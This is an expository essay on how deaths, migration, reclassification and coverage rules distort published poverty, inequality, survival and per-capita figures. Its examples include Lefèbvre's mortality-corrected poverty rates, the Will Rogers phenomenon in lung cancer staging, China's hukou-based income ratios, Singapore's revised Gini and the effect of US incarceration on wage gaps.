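For their European comparison, Lefèbvre and colleagues used 2007 survey data on people aged 60 and over in 11 countries, with a poverty line at 60 per cent of median income. They had life expectancy by education but not by income, so they used the education figures to estimate life expectancy for each income class. They then enlarged each class to the size it would have had if its members had lived as long as the richest class of the same sex in the same country. In Estonia, 60-year-old men could expect to live another 11.7 years if they were in the lowest class and another 21.6 if they were in the highest, so they added 85 missing men for every 100 living men in the lowest class. The corresponding figure for Sweden was 11.

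| Country | Survivors only | Dead at their past income | Dead at the welfare-neutral income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 24.9% | 25.5% | 27.8% |
| Estonia | 24.5% | 26.2% | 38.5% |
| Italy | 20.8% | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| Sweden | 10.2% | 10.4% | 14.3% |
| Czech Republic | 5.5% | 5.7% | 19.0% |

Portugal has slightly more old-age poverty than Estonia before the correction and less afterwards. The initial gap between the two survey estimates is only 0.4 percentage points, so the reversal is better evidence that a ranking can change than of which country had more poverty. With past incomes, the correction adds between 0.2 and 1.7 points in the 11 countries. With welfare-neutral incomes, it adds as much as 14 points and reverses the gap between men and women in four countries. In the Czech Republic, for example, the rate among survivors is 2.6 per cent for men and 7.6 per cent for women, but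 counting early deaths as poverty raises these rates to 24.3 and 14.4 per cent.

These figures hold the poverty line fixed. In the earlier paper by Lefebvre and colleagues, adding the missing people at their past incomes raised poverty among the over-60s in Belgium in 2006 from 20.8 to 21.7 per cent. But most of the added people had low incomes, so they also lowered the median and with it the poverty line. With the new line, the rate was 20.5 per cent. The small correction therefore disappears if poverty is relative and the dead are counted in setting the line. The larger correction, which uses welfare-neutral incomes, remains. It gives a Belgian rate of 29.0 per cent with the old line and 27.3 per cent with the new one.

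Another objection is that the dead would have changed the economy if they had lived. *Premature mortality and poverty measurement in an OLG economy* (Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere, 2019) models this with overlapping generations of workers and retired people. More survivors would mean less capital per worker, and many of the added people would have saved little. Both effects lower wages and raise poverty. But people who expect to live longer save more, which raises wages, so in theory the net effect could go either way. In the model fitted to France from 1820 to 2010, the first two effects were stronger, so ordinary measures still understated poverty.

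### Air pollution and old-age poverty in the United States

The European figures come from adding hypothetical people to the data. In *Missing Poor in the U.S.*, Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2019) instead tested whether old-age poverty is lower where the mortality gap between rich and poor is wider. They used 696 yearly observations of US states from 2001 to 2014, and measured the gap by dividing the life expectancy of the richest quarter of the population by that of the poorest quarter.

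A simple correlation could mislead, because poverty may itself widen the mortality gap. The researchers therefore used fine-particle air pollution as an *instrument*, a variable that affects old-age poverty only by changing the mortality gap. Pollution should widen the gap because it harms poor people more, and they argue that it affects old-age poverty in no other way. They also controlled for lasting differences between states, national changes from year to year and, in the fuller versions of the analysis, economic conditions, inequality and welfare spending.

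With the instrument and these controls, a 1 per cent rise in the life-expectancy ratio lowers the poverty rate at 65 and over by about 9 per cent. Without the instrument, the figure is 1.6 to 1.9 per cent. These are relative changes, so a fall of 9 per cent takes a poverty rate of 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent. A 1 per cent change in the ratio is not small, because in 2014 the ratio ranged only from about 1.06 to 1.17 across states.

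The paper then estimates what each state's poverty rate would be if rich and poor people lived equally long. It reports increases of 1 to 3 percentage points, enough to move Maryland above Massachusetts. These increases are hard to reconcile with the 9 per cent effect. In a state with a ratio of 1.10 and a poverty rate of 10 per cent, the instrumented estimate implies that removing the gap would raise the rate to about 24 per cent. The lower estimate of 1.6 per cent implies a rise to 11.6 per cent, which fits the reported increases and the European results much better.

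The instrument may also be flawed. If polluted places have more industry and therefore better pensions, the method would wrongly attribute the pensions' reduction in poverty to early deaths. The authors call the study a "first pass" because it uses state averages. The direction of the effect is plausible, but I would not rely on its estimated size.

### Counting lost years instead of lost incomes

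In *Too Young to Die*, Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2021) do not impute incomes to the dead. In their example, the women in a poor population would later escape poverty and the men would not, so the survivors are poor if all the women die but not if all the men die. Early deaths are equally common in both cases, so Baland et al. consider the first worse. A measure that imputes to the dead the incomes they would have had gives both cases the same score.

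They instead count each person as non-poor, poor or prematurely dead, where premature means before a chosen age $\hat a$. Let $f$ be the number of living people who are not poor, $p$ the number who are poor, and $d$ the number who died before $\hat a$ and would still be younger than $\hat a$ today. Their first measure, *inherited deprivation*, is

$$ID = \frac{p + \gamma d}{f + p + d}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of a lost year relative to a year in poverty. Their second, *generated deprivation*, replaces $d$ with all the future years lost through this year's deaths:

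$$d^{GD} = \sum_{a=0}^{\hat a-1} n_a\,\mu_a\,(\hat a - a - 1)$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of people aged $a$ and $\mu_a$ is the share of them who die this year. With a threshold of 50, a death at age 20 adds 29 lost years. The two measures agree when birth and death rates have been constant for long enough, but after a disaster they count the lost years at different times. Inherited deprivation in Rwanda still includes children who died in the 1994 genocide, whereas generated deprivation counts all their lost years in 1994. The paper's estimates use generated deprivation because it needs only current death rates.

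Those estimates cover 113 low- and middle-income countries and use a poverty line of 1.90 dollars a day, a threshold of 50 years and a weight of 1. In 2015, people in these countries spent 703 million years in poverty and lost 402 million to early death. The lost years made up 36 per cent of the total of 1,105 million, up from 27 per cent in 1990. Including them raises total deprivation in 2015 by 57 per cent compared with counting poverty alone. Deaths of children aged five or under accounted for nearly 70 per cent of the years lost in 2015.

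The authors describe 36 per cent as a minimum because they chose cautious values. With a threshold of 80, the understatement would exceed 60 per cent. But 36 per cent is a minimum only for readers who accept a threshold of at least 50 and a weight of at least 1.

Including deaths can also change the direction of a trend. In Botswana, the poverty rate fell by 12 per cent between 1990 and 2001 while HIV greatly increased mortality, and generated deprivation hardly changed. In the Comoros, the poverty rate rose by 60 per cent between 1990 and 2015, but generated deprivation fell by 23 per cent because far fewer people died young. Poverty and generated deprivation moved in opposite directions in 8.4 per cent of the five-year comparisons.

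### Objections to a single scale

Some composite indices instead average the poverty rate with a separate death rate, but Baland and colleagues show that this can count the same change, from poor to dead, first as a loss and then as a gain. Suppose a society has four people, two of them poor. If one poor person dies, the poverty rate falls from a half to a third and the share of people who have died early rises from zero to a quarter, so the average of the two rises from 0.25 to 0.29. If the other poor person also dies, the average falls back to 0.25. This happens because the poverty rate covers only the living, while the death rate covers everyone. Inherited deprivation uses one reference population for both, and with a weight of 1 it is 0.5 in all three cases.

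That constancy also shows how much depends on the weight. At a weight of 1, each year lost to an early death counts as much as a year lived in poverty, so in generated deprivation a death at age 20 counts the same as 29 years of poverty. The authors argue that the weight should be at least 1 because few poor people choose suicide, which suggests that most prefer poverty to death. The argument is reasonable, but people also refrain from suicide out of fear, faith or duty to their families. It also sets no upper limit, so governments that choose different weights, such as 1 and 5, will disagree about which countries are making progress.

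A single total also doesn't show whether poverty and early death fall on the same people. Many would consider it worse if they did, but both measures give the same result either way. Baland and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest counting people who spend more than a set number of years either poor or prematurely dead, but few countries have the data to do so.

Publishing the poverty rate and life expectancy side by side would avoid the weight. Kanbur and Mukherjee considered this but objected that the poverty rate would still leave out the poor who had died.

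The combined measures are still partly open to that objection. With a threshold of 50, the death of a poor 60-year-old adds no lost years and removes one poor person, so both measures improve. When someone dies before 50, generated deprivation records the loss only in the year of the death, and the person drops out of the figure from the next year. A government judged only on its last year in office would therefore still look better if poor people had died earlier in its term.

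## Moving people between groups and between places

Death and emigration remove people from the population used to calculate an average. Published figures can also improve when the population stays the same and people only move between groups within it. Statisticians report separate averages for cities and villages, for provinces, and for stages of a disease. A single move can raise the average of both the group a person leaves and the group they join.

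### How one move raises two averages

A group's mean rises when someone below it leaves or someone above it joins. So moving a person from a group with a higher mean to one with a lower mean raises both means if the person's value lies between them. The mean over everyone in both groups stays the same because the people and their values haven't changed.

Suppose one group has incomes of 30, 40 and 50, and another has incomes of 10 and 14. Moving the person with 30 to the poorer group raises the richer group's mean from 40 to 45 and the poorer group's from 12 to 18. The income of 40 is now between the two means, so moving the person who has it raises both means again.

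| Richer group | Poorer group | Group means | Ratio of means | Pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 40, 50 | 10, 14 | 40 and 12 | 3.3 | 28.8 |
| 40, 50 | 10, 14, 30 | 45 and 18 | 2.5 | 28.8 |
| 50 | 10, 14, 30, 40 | 50 and 23.5 | 2.1 | 28.8 |

The pooled mean stays at 28.8 because each move puts more of the five people in the poorer group, which exactly offsets the rise in both group means. An optimiser judged on the simple average of the two group means would still show an improvement, from 26 to 31.5 and then to 36.75.

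This is called the *Will Rogers phenomenon*, after the American comedian. He is said to have joked that the people who left Oklahoma for California in the 1930s raised the average intelligence of both states.

A move in the opposite direction lowers both means. The ratio between them is harder to predict. If the richer group had incomes of 13, 50 and 57, its mean would still be 40, but moving the person with 13 to the poorer group would raise the ratio from 3.3 to 4.3, because the richer group's mean would rise to 53.5 while the poorer group's would rise only slightly.

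Moving people between groups does not affect indices computed over all five people, such as the Gini coefficient. But it can change the share of total inequality that comes from differences between groups, which analysts often report. Measured by the mean log deviation, that share is 89 per cent before the first move and 60 per cent after it. The rest is inequality within the groups.

### Cancer stages and better scans

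Doctors stage cancer by how far it has spread, and hospitals and researchers compare survival within each stage. In *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher in the later group, overall and in each of the three main stages.

The later patients had undergone many new imaging procedures, which could reveal secondary tumours that caused no symptoms. Doctors therefore put many patients who would previously have been in a good stage into a bad one. These patients had a worse outlook than the others in the good stage but a better one than those already in the bad stage, so moving them raised survival rates in both.

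Reclassification can't explain the rise in overall survival, since it leaves the pooled figure unchanged. Feinstein and colleagues also found a *zero-time shift*, meaning that survival was counted from an earlier point in the disease for the later patients. If doctors find a cancer three months sooner and the patient dies on the same date, measured survival is three months longer. When the researchers classified both groups by symptoms, which new scanners do not alter, survival was similar.

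In a later study, Pfister, Wells, Chan and Feinstein (1990) isolated the effect of reclassification by staging the same patients twice, first using only the older kinds of diagnostic data and then using all the available data. With the traditional three stages, 15 per cent of patients moved from stage I or II to stage III (summarised in Testa, Nahum and colleagues, 1999, *The «Will Rogers Effect» on Stage Grading*).

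| Stage | Six-month survival, older data | Six-month survival, all data |
|---|---|---|
| I | 83% | 89% |
| II | 61% | 62% |
| III | 39% | 44% |

The patients and their dates of death were the same, so none of the improvement was real. A finer classification had more boundaries for patients to cross. With a five-stage system, 25 per cent of them changed stage, and median survival in stage I rose from 31.6 to 46.9 months.

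The problem can also affect clinical trials. If one treatment involves surgery, surgeons see the tumour and can stage it more accurately than doctors treating the comparison group. Testa and colleagues cite five-year survival rates for lung cancer that are higher at every reported stage when staging is based on surgery. In stage IIA, for example, the rate was 55 per cent, compared with 34 per cent when staging was done before surgery. Some of that difference may reflect the better health of people who are fit for an operation.

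None of these studies describes gaming. Better staging can help doctors choose a treatment, and higher survival within each stage is a side effect. However, a hospital judged on survival by stage would have an incentive to look harder for hidden tumours whether or not this helped patients. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* discusses a related problem with a quality standard for how thoroughly surgeons examine lymph nodes during lung cancer operations. More thorough examination moves patients with hidden spread into a worse stage, which raises survival in both stages. The resulting association between thoroughness and survival seems to justify the standard. Measuring survival among all patients together avoids this error but not the zero-time shift.

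### When villages become cities

China's urban-rural income gap has the same weakness. The usual measure divides the average income in urban areas by the average income in rural areas. Between 2002 and 2023, the urban share of the population rose from 39 to 66 per cent, so hundreds of millions of people switched from the rural group to the urban one. Many of them did so without moving house. According to one estimate, the reclassification of rural areas as urban accounted for 42 per cent of urban population growth from 2000 to 2010, about as much as migration did.

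Gustafsson, Cai and Sicular (2025), in *China's Urban-Rural Income Gap*, point out that such changes can alter the gap even if nobody's income changes. Whether it widens or narrows depends on who is reclassified. In the example above, suppose the people with 40 and 50 are urban and those with 10, 14 and 30 are rural. The average incomes are 45 and 18, a ratio of 2.5. If the authorities reclassify the home of the person with 30 as urban, both averages fall and the ratio rises to 3.3. If they instead reclassify a rural person whose income is exactly the rural average, the rural average stays the same, the urban average falls and the gap narrows.

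To avoid this, Gustafsson and colleagues classify people by their *hukou* in 2002, or at birth for those born later. The hukou is the household registration that has long divided China's population into agricultural and non-agricultural categories with different rights to schooling, pensions and other public services. A farmer registered as agricultural in 2002 who later settles in Shanghai and obtains an urban hukou still counts as rural.

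Their data come from the China Household Income Project, a series of large surveys, and cover the 12 provinces included in every round.

| Urban-rural income ratio | 2002 | 2007 | 2013 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current residence | 2.89 | 3.41 | 2.97 | 3.07 | 2.47 |
| By current hukou | 2.45 | 2.46 | 2.52 | 1.90 | 1.74 |
| By hukou in 2002 | 2.45 | – | 2.07 | 1.56 | 1.61 |

Between 2013 and 2018, the usual measure rose slightly, which would suggest that rural people were falling behind, but the measure with fixed groups fell by a quarter, which would suggest that they were catching up quickly. The two differ because people who left the countryside or obtained an urban hukou tended to earn more than those who did not, and the usual measure removes them from the rural average once they move or change hukou.

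The choice also affects how important the gap seems. In 2023 the gap accounted for 23 per cent of national inequality when the researchers grouped people by residence, but only 10 per cent when they used hukou in 2002. Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that policymakers should focus more on inequality within the two groups.

That conclusion answers the question of how people of rural origin have fared, but a government deciding how much to spend on village clinics needs to know the incomes of people who live in villages now. The paper therefore recommends using both measures. It also suggests that urbanisation reforms launched in 2014 helped rural people catch up. The timing is consistent with this, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the reforms from that of other changes in those years.

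Fixing the groups also requires a record of each person's past status. The 2007 survey had no such record, so a figure is missing from the table. The groups still change as people die and children are born. A past status is harder to change than a current address, but the measure does not follow individuals, because the surveys interview different people in different years.

An honest change of definition also complicates the series. In 2013, the National Bureau of Statistics revised its definition of household income, which lowered average urban income by 2 per cent and raised average rural income by 6 per cent. The bureau published figures on both definitions for 2013 and 2014, so Gustafsson and colleagues could convert the later years to the old one. Without their correction, the residence-based ratio for 2013 is 2.74 instead of 2.97, and the fall since 2007 looks about 50 per cent larger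 than it was.

### Dividing by the wrong population

Another error arises when statistics count migrants' output in one place and the migrants themselves in another. For most of the three decades after China's economic reforms began in 1978, provinces calculated GDP per head by dividing local output by the number of people with a local hukou (household registration). The number of people living away from where they were registered grew from fewer than five million in 1978 to more than 200 million by 2010.

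Suppose a coastal and an inland province have 100 registered people each. Each person produces 20 on the coast and 10 inland, so GDP per head is twice as high on the coast. Ten people then move from the inland province to the coast, where they produce 20 each, but they stay registered inland. GDP is now 2,200 on the coast and 900 inland. Dividing by the 110 and 90 people who live in each province still gives a GDP per head of 20 and 10. Dividing by the 100 people registered in each gives 22 and 9, which raises the ratio from 2 to about 2.4. The move raised the migrants' output and left everyone else's unchanged, but figures published per registered person show regional inequality getting worse.

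Li and Gibson (2012), in *Rising Regional Income Inequality in China*, measured this error. In 2000, the coastal province of Guangdong had 75 million registered people and 86 million residents, so the official method overstated its GDP per head by 15 per cent. The city of Shenzhen had just over one million registered people and seven million residents, an overstatement of almost 600 per cent. By 2010, using registered population would have overstated GDP per head by 55 per cent in Beijing and 63 per cent in Shanghai. It would have understated GDP per head in three inland provinces that had lost many migrants, where output per resident was about 15 per cent higher than output per registered person.

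Inequality between provinces therefore seemed to rise much faster than it did. Between 1990 and 2000, the increase in the Theil index was 66 per cent larger in the official figures than in the corrected figures, which measure output per resident. The increase was 38 per cent larger for the Gini and 94 per cent larger for the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). In the corrected figures, inequality rose from 1990 to 1993, changed little until 2004 and was back near its 1990 level by 2010.

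Provinces then switched to dividing by residents, which was the right method, but the switch introduced new distortions. When Beijing and Shanghai switched in 2005, the population used in their published figures jumped by more than 30 per cent that year. That alone would lower GDP per head by almost a quarter. In the official series, the Theil index of inequality rose by 2.9 per cent a year until 2003 and then fell by 5.6 per cent a year until 2010. When Li and Gibson used the same denominator throughout, whether registered or resident population, inequality did not start to fall until 2005.

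The false turning point appeared while the government was investing heavily in western China to reduce regional inequality. In the official figures, the part of the Theil index due to the coastal-inland gap grew by only 10 per cent between 2000 and 2005. With residents as the denominator throughout, it grew by 27 per cent. The change of denominator therefore explains much of the apparent stabilisation that some researchers had credited to the investment.

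The provinces also switched in different years, some as early as 1990 and Guizhou not until 2008. A migrant could therefore count as a resident in one province and as a registered person in another. Li and Gibson estimate that up to 26 million people were counted twice. An earlier study by the geographers Chan and Wang found that regional inequality had levelled off after 1995. It did not correct for this double count, but Li and Gibson's own series supports its main finding.

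Switching to counting residents raises a province's published GDP per head if people have left and lowers it if people have moved in. Officials who wanted to look successful would therefore have switched early in provinces that had lost people and late in provinces that had gained them. Li and Gibson found no clear relationship between the switching dates and migration or population size. This evidence favours poor coordination over manipulation as the explanation, although it cannot rule out manipulation in an individual province.

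The corrected series also has weaknesses. Only censuses and the smaller surveys held between them counted migrants reliably, so the figures for other years are estimates, which the statistics bureau revised in 2011. Cities and counties have no revised series. Gibson and Li (2015), in *The Erroneous Use of China's Population and per capita Data*, reviewed 94 economics articles that used subnational Chinese data and found that more than 80 per cent misinterpreted it, most often by using the wrong count of people or workers.

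### Canada's recovery in GDP per head

A change in a per-capita figure can be hard to interpret even when the numerator and denominator are both correct. During 2025 and 2026, Canada's population and GDP fell while its GDP per head recovered. The federal government had lowered its immigration targets in 2024, after several years of very fast population growth, and had set out to reduce the number of temporary residents, such as foreign students and workers.

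GDP per head rises whenever the population falls by a larger percentage than GDP does. If a country's population falls by 1 per cent in a year through emigration alone, and its GDP falls by 0.2 per cent, GDP per head rises by 0.81 per cent. How much of this is a real gain depends on what the emigrants produced before they left.

| Leavers' output, relative to the average | Composition effect | Change among people who stayed |
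|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | +0.81% |
| Half | +0.51% | +0.30% |
| One fifth | +0.81% | 0 |
| Nothing | +1.01% | −0.20% |

The figures in the table are hypothetical, but they show why Canada's population, GDP and GDP per head fit two accounts of what happened. In the favourable account, slower population growth helped those who stayed. Fewer workers share the same machines, buildings and roads, employers have to compete harder for staff, and output per person rises. Emigration can have such effects. *Income per natural* (Clemens and Pritchett, 2008) cites a study which found that average wages in Mexico rose by 8 per cent because about 16 per cent of working-age men had left for the United States. That result concerns wages over several decades, so it is weak evidence about output in Canada over two years.

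Sceptics argue that the recovery in GDP per head is mostly a composition effect of temporary residents leaving, because many of them are students who work part-time or people in low-paid jobs. An analyst who discounts the recovery for this reason should also discount the earlier weakness, since by the same reasoning the arrival of temporary residents made it look worse than it was for people already in Canada.

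A statistician would need the stayers' average income, from linked records such as tax files, to decide between the accounts. That average would still reflect trade, interest rates and everything else that affected the economy, as well as immigration policy. Errors in the population count could matter too. If people stay and work after their permits expire but drop out of the population estimates, the denominator falls while their output remains in the numerator, as it did in coastal China.

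The government justified its lower targets mainly by the pressure on housing and public services, so the rise in GDP per head that comes from a change in the population's makeup is better described as a side effect than as gaming. Presenting the whole recovery as a gain in Canadians' living standards would still be misleading. Neither account covers what happened to the people who left.

### Counting people by where they were born

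Clemens and Pritchett proposed *income per natural*, the mean income of everyone born in a country, wherever they now live. They illustrated the need for it with a woman from El Salvador. If she moves from a village to a factory job in the capital and earns 30 per cent more, El Salvador's average income rises. If she moves to Texas and earns 500 per cent more, the average leaves out her gain, except perhaps for any money she sends home.

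Let $y$ be income per resident at home, $y^*$ the average income of people who have emigrated, and $\theta$ the share of people born in the country who live abroad. Income per natural is

$$\tilde y = (1-\theta)\,y + \theta\,y^*$$

and it exceeds income per resident by the proportion

$$\frac{\tilde y - y}{y} = \theta\,\frac{y^* - y}{y}$$

If 20 per cent of the people born in a country live abroad and earn four times the average at home, income per natural is 60 per cent higher than income per resident.

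Clemens and Pritchett calculated the incomes of emigrants living in the United States using the 2000 US census, which had data on more than 1.2 million foreign-born people from 147 countries. Most other rich countries record where immigrants come from but not what they earn, so they estimated how immigrants' incomes in the United States varied with education, country of origin and other characteristics, and applied the results to those countries. They combined these incomes with GDP per head in the emigrants' home countries, in dollars adjusted for price differences.

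| Country, 2000 | GDP per resident | Income per natural | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guyana | 3,922 | 7,985 | +104% |
| Jamaica | 3,596 | 6,517 | +81% |
| Albania | 1,650 | 2,641 | +60% |
| Haiti | 1,619 | 2,234 | +38% |
| Philippines | 4,030 | 4,475 | +11% |
| India | 2,364 | 2,405 | +1.7% |
| Mexico | 9,197 | 9,276 | +0.9% |

The differences are largest in small countries, but they also occur in larger ones. About 1.1 billion people lived in a group of countries whose combined income per natural was at least 10 per cent higher than their combined GDP per head.

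The extrapolation from the United States is the weakest step, and the researchers tested it with Australian census data. Predicted and actual incomes had a correlation of 0.75 across countries of birth, and the method underestimated immigrants' incomes for 94 of 99 countries. Assuming instead that every emigrant earned 35 per cent of the destination's GDP per head made little difference to the main results. The number of countries where income per natural differed from GDP per head by more than 30 per cent fell from 12 to 10.

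Mexico's tiny difference is surprising, since 13 million people born in Mexico lived in the United States. One reason is that the calculation compares emigrants' household income with GDP per head at home. GDP includes company profits, investment and public spending that households never receive as income, so the comparison tends to understate what emigrants gain. Clemens and Pritchett's poverty figures, which use household data for both countries, show a large gap. In Mexico, 14 per cent of people lived above a poverty line of 10 dollars a day, compared with 76 per cent of Mexican-born people in the United States. Of the Haitian-born people above that line in Haiti and the United States, 82 per cent lived in the United States.

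These figures don't show how much emigration itself raised anyone's income, because people who emigrate might have earned more than average even if they had stayed. A visa lottery for Tongans who wanted to move to New Zealand gives a rough measure of this bias. Winners who moved earned 425 New Zealand dollars a week, losers who stayed in Tonga earned 104, and people who had never applied earned 41. Comparing migrants with non-applicants gives a gain of 383 dollars, while the fairer comparison with the losers gives 320. From this and similar evidence for Mexico and India, Clemens and Pritchett estimate that migration caused at least three quarters of the difference between income per natural and income per resident in most poor countries.

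Targeting income per natural would remove the reward for driving poor people out. If the 80 poorer people left the hypothetical town and still earned 10 elsewhere, income per resident would rise from 16 to 40. Income per natural would stay at 16, assuming everyone was born in the town, and would then rise or fall with the incomes of those who left. Attracting wealthy newcomers would raise it only if their presence raised the incomes of people born there.

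The published estimates protect against gaming less well than the definition does, because they treat everyone living in a country as if they had been born there. This hardly matters in Guyana, but in a country with many immigrants, such as Canada, the average can still change as immigrants arrive and leave, just because different people are being counted. The estimates also omit emigrants to places outside the rich OECD countries, such as the Gulf states and Singapore, and probably miss many undocumented migrants.

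Even with perfect data, a government judged on this measure alone could neglect its foreign-born residents, because their incomes would count towards the figures for their countries of birth. The measure also still excludes people who have died, so the mortality paradox remains.

Income per natural is also a poor guide to how well a government runs its economy, because it includes wages that people born in the country earn elsewhere. Somalia's figure for 2000 was 29 per cent higher than its GDP per head, partly because people who had fled earned more abroad. A government that made life unbearable for its poorest citizens could raise its income per natural if they found refuge in a richer country, even if they lost a great deal by leaving.

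## People left out of official statistics

People can live in a country but be missing from its figures. A figure's *coverage* is the share of its target population that is included in the data. Coverage can change from one year to the next even if nobody arrives, leaves or dies.

### Three points at which people drop out

A statistics office starts from a legal definition of the population. The US unemployment rate, for example, covers the "civilian noninstitutional population". *Population Level* (2026), a page on FRED, the Federal Reserve's data service, defines this as people aged 16 and over who are not on active military duty or living in prisons, mental hospitals or homes for the aged. Even a well-run survey leaves out everyone outside the definition.

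The office then needs a *sampling frame*, the list of addresses or people it samples from. Someone who sleeps in a car or rents an unregistered room may fit the legal definition but cannot be selected.

Finally, some of the selected households refuse to answer or are never at home. The office compensates by *reweighting*: it gives the people who did answer more weight, so that the totals match outside estimates of the population by age, sex and other characteristics. In effect, this assumes that missing people resemble respondents in the same group. If a share $s$ of a group is missing, respondents average $m_R$ and the missing people average $m_M$, the group's published mean is wrong by

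$$s\,(m_R - m_M)$$

The hypothetical town of 80 people with incomes of 10 and 20 people with incomes of 40 shows which way the errors go.

| Who is missing | Mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 | 0.300 |
| Half of the poor | 20 | 0.333 |
| All of the poor | 40 | 0 |
| Half of the rich | 13.3 | 0.222 |
| Half of each group | 16 | 0.300 |

As with removals, missing poor people make the mean too high. The Gini is usually too low if the missing people are at the extremes and too high if they are near the middle. Losing half of each group leaves both measures unchanged, so a low response rate doesn't prove that a figure is wrong. Scaling the weights back up to 100 people would not correct any of the other rows, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the indices. To correct them, the office would need to know how many poor and how many rich people are in the population.

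### Singapore's two Gini coefficients

In February 2026, Singapore changed which households and what income its Gini coefficient covers. The Gini had previously covered employment income in resident households with at least one worker. A resident household is one whose reference person, such as its main earner or oldest member, is a citizen or permanent resident. The Gini in the Singapore Department of Statistics' *Key Household Income Trends, 2025* covers all resident households and all *market income*, which adds rent, investment income, pensions and similar receipts to earnings. Before taxes and transfers, the 2025 Gini was 0.426 on the old basis and 0.452 on the new one, according to The Online Citizen's *Non-employment income to be included in Singapore’s annual household income report* (2026). After taxes and transfers, it was 0.359 on the old basis and 0.379 on the new one, according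 to the Singapore Ministry of Finance's *Occasional Paper on Income Growth, Inequality, and Mobility Trends in Singapore* (2026). All four figures use household income per member, and other equivalence scales give different values.

By the ministry's account, which The Online Citizen summarised, counting non-employment income made the distribution more even among households with a worker. Adding households with little or no employment income then raised the Gini. The wider coverage therefore raised the Gini by more than the net increase of 0.026.

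The earlier formula for people with no income gives a rough upper limit on how much the wider coverage added to the Gini. In 2025, 14.2 per cent of resident households had no worker. If none of them had any income, an overall Gini of 0.452 would imply a Gini of 0.361 among the other households. They do have some income, but it is mostly low: over half of the households with only non-working people aged 65 and over are in the poorest tenth. So the Gini for market income in households with a worker was probably between 0.36 and 0.426, and the wider coverage added between 0.026 and 0.09.

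That result only partly supports the critics of the old measure. Ng, a social policy researcher at the National University of Singapore, writes that the old measure could understate inequality because it left out the poorest households without work and the capital income of the richest households. Leaving out the workless households did lower the Gini, but leaving out capital income did not, at least in the recorded data. This is because just over half of recorded non-employment income is interest and payouts from the Central Provident Fund, a compulsory savings scheme. Interest from the fund is three times as high per person in the richest tenth as in the second-poorest, whereas employment income is 19 times as high. Ng may be right about actual incomes, however, because the ministry warns that wealthier households may under-report their investments.

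The old coverage could also have distorted the trend, because a household left the reference population when its last worker retired. The share of households made up only of non-working older people grew from 5.3 per cent in 2015 to 9.2 per cent in 2025. An earlier report by the Singapore Department of Statistics gives the old series up to 2024.

| Gini before taxes and transfers | 2015 | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
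|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment income, households with a worker | 0.463 | 0.452 | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| Market income, all resident households | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.460 | 0.452 |

Inequality fell slightly more on the new basis, by 0.042 compared with 0.037, so the old coverage did not create the decline.

When members of parliament asked about the old method, the Singapore Ministry of Finance replied in *Singapore’s Gini Coefficient Over Last 10 Years* (2023) that data on non-work income were more prone to under-reporting and measurement errors. By September 2025, the ministry was studying how to measure this income better, according to *Understating Gini Coefficient and Under-accounting of Income Inequality* (2025). The department's press release on *Key Household Income Trends, 2025* (2026) cites the growing number of retired households as a reason for the change.

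Many foreign workers remain outside the figure. Ng counts more than 200,000 holders of Employment Passes, which are for professionals, and almost 1.2 million holders of Work Permits, who include construction and domestic workers. Together they make up a third of the labour force. The Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Minister Lim Hng Kiang's Written Reply to Parliament Question on Gini Coefficient* (2015) explained that the government had no data on foreigners outside resident households. Foreigners in resident households are counted, except for domestic helpers, and the department's *Understanding the Changes to Household Income Data* confirms that the new series still excludes the income of live-in domestic workers. The government could survey the missing workers, since it issues their passes.

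Ng argues that the two groups are at the top and bottom of the distribution, so leaving them out understates inequality among everyone living in Singapore. This is most convincing for the low-paid. Average market income in 2025 was about 5,580 Singapore dollars a month per household member. Under the earlier rule for adding one person, someone who lives alone on less than about 2,100 dollars a month is certain to raise the Gini. A high earner is certain to raise it only if their household has more than about 14,800 dollars a month per member, which many professionals with families will not reach. Adding more than a million people at once could have a different effect from adding one, though it seems likely to raise the Gini.

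There is no evidence that officials chose either exclusion to make inequality look lower. The 2026 revision meets the tests of an honest redefinition especially well because it raised the published figure, and the department recalculated the series back to 2015 and still publishes the old series.

### Prisoners and the gap between Black and white men

The US definition of the population leaves out prisoners, and this omission mattered more as the prison population grew several-fold from the 1970s. If a share $i$ of a group is in prison and a share $e$ of the rest is employed, a household survey shows an employment rate of $e$. Including prisoners and counting them as not employed lowers the rate to $(1-i)e$.

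*Collateral Costs* (Western and Pettit, 2010) reported that one in 12 working-age Black men was behind bars, compared with one in 87 white men. Suppose that 75 per cent of the men outside prison in both groups had jobs. A household survey, which leaves out prisoners, would show no gap. Counting prisoners as jobless would lower the employment rate to 68.8 per cent for Black men and 74.1 per cent for white men, a gap of more than five percentage points.

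The effect was far larger among young men with little schooling. Of Black men aged 20 to 34 who had not finished high school, 37 per cent were in prison or jail and 26 per cent had jobs. A survey that left out prisoners would put the group's employment rate at about 41 per cent, some 15 points too high.

The wage gap leaves out jobless men as well as prisoners, because average wages cover only people who work. If these men would have earned less than the average, omitting them raises their group's average wage, especially for Black men, because a larger share of them are out of work or in prison. Sending more low-paid Black men to prison can therefore narrow the measured wage gap without raising anyone's pay.

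*Black-White Wage Inequality, Employment Rates, and Incarceration* (Western and Pettit, 2005) estimates how much the wage gap between Black and white men grows when men without work, including prisoners, are counted. Among working-age men in 1999, the gap grew by 7 to 20 per cent, so a gap of 20 per cent would become one of 21.4 to 24 per cent. Among men aged 22 to 30, it grew by as much as 58 per cent. About two thirds of the apparent rise in young Black men's relative wages between 1985 and 1998 came from changes in who was working. The adjustment covers ordinary joblessness as well as prison, so it doesn't isolate the effect of missing prisoners. It also depends on the wages that the researchers assume non-workers would have earned.

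In *Invisible Men* (2012), Pettit extended the argument to statistics on schooling and voting, which also exaggerate Black progress when they leave out prisoners. Later studies used census data, which include people in institutions. Neal and Rick concluded in *The Prison Boom and the Lack of Black Progress after Smith and Welch* (2014) that most Black men were no better off relative to white men than they had been a few years after the civil rights laws of the mid-1960s.

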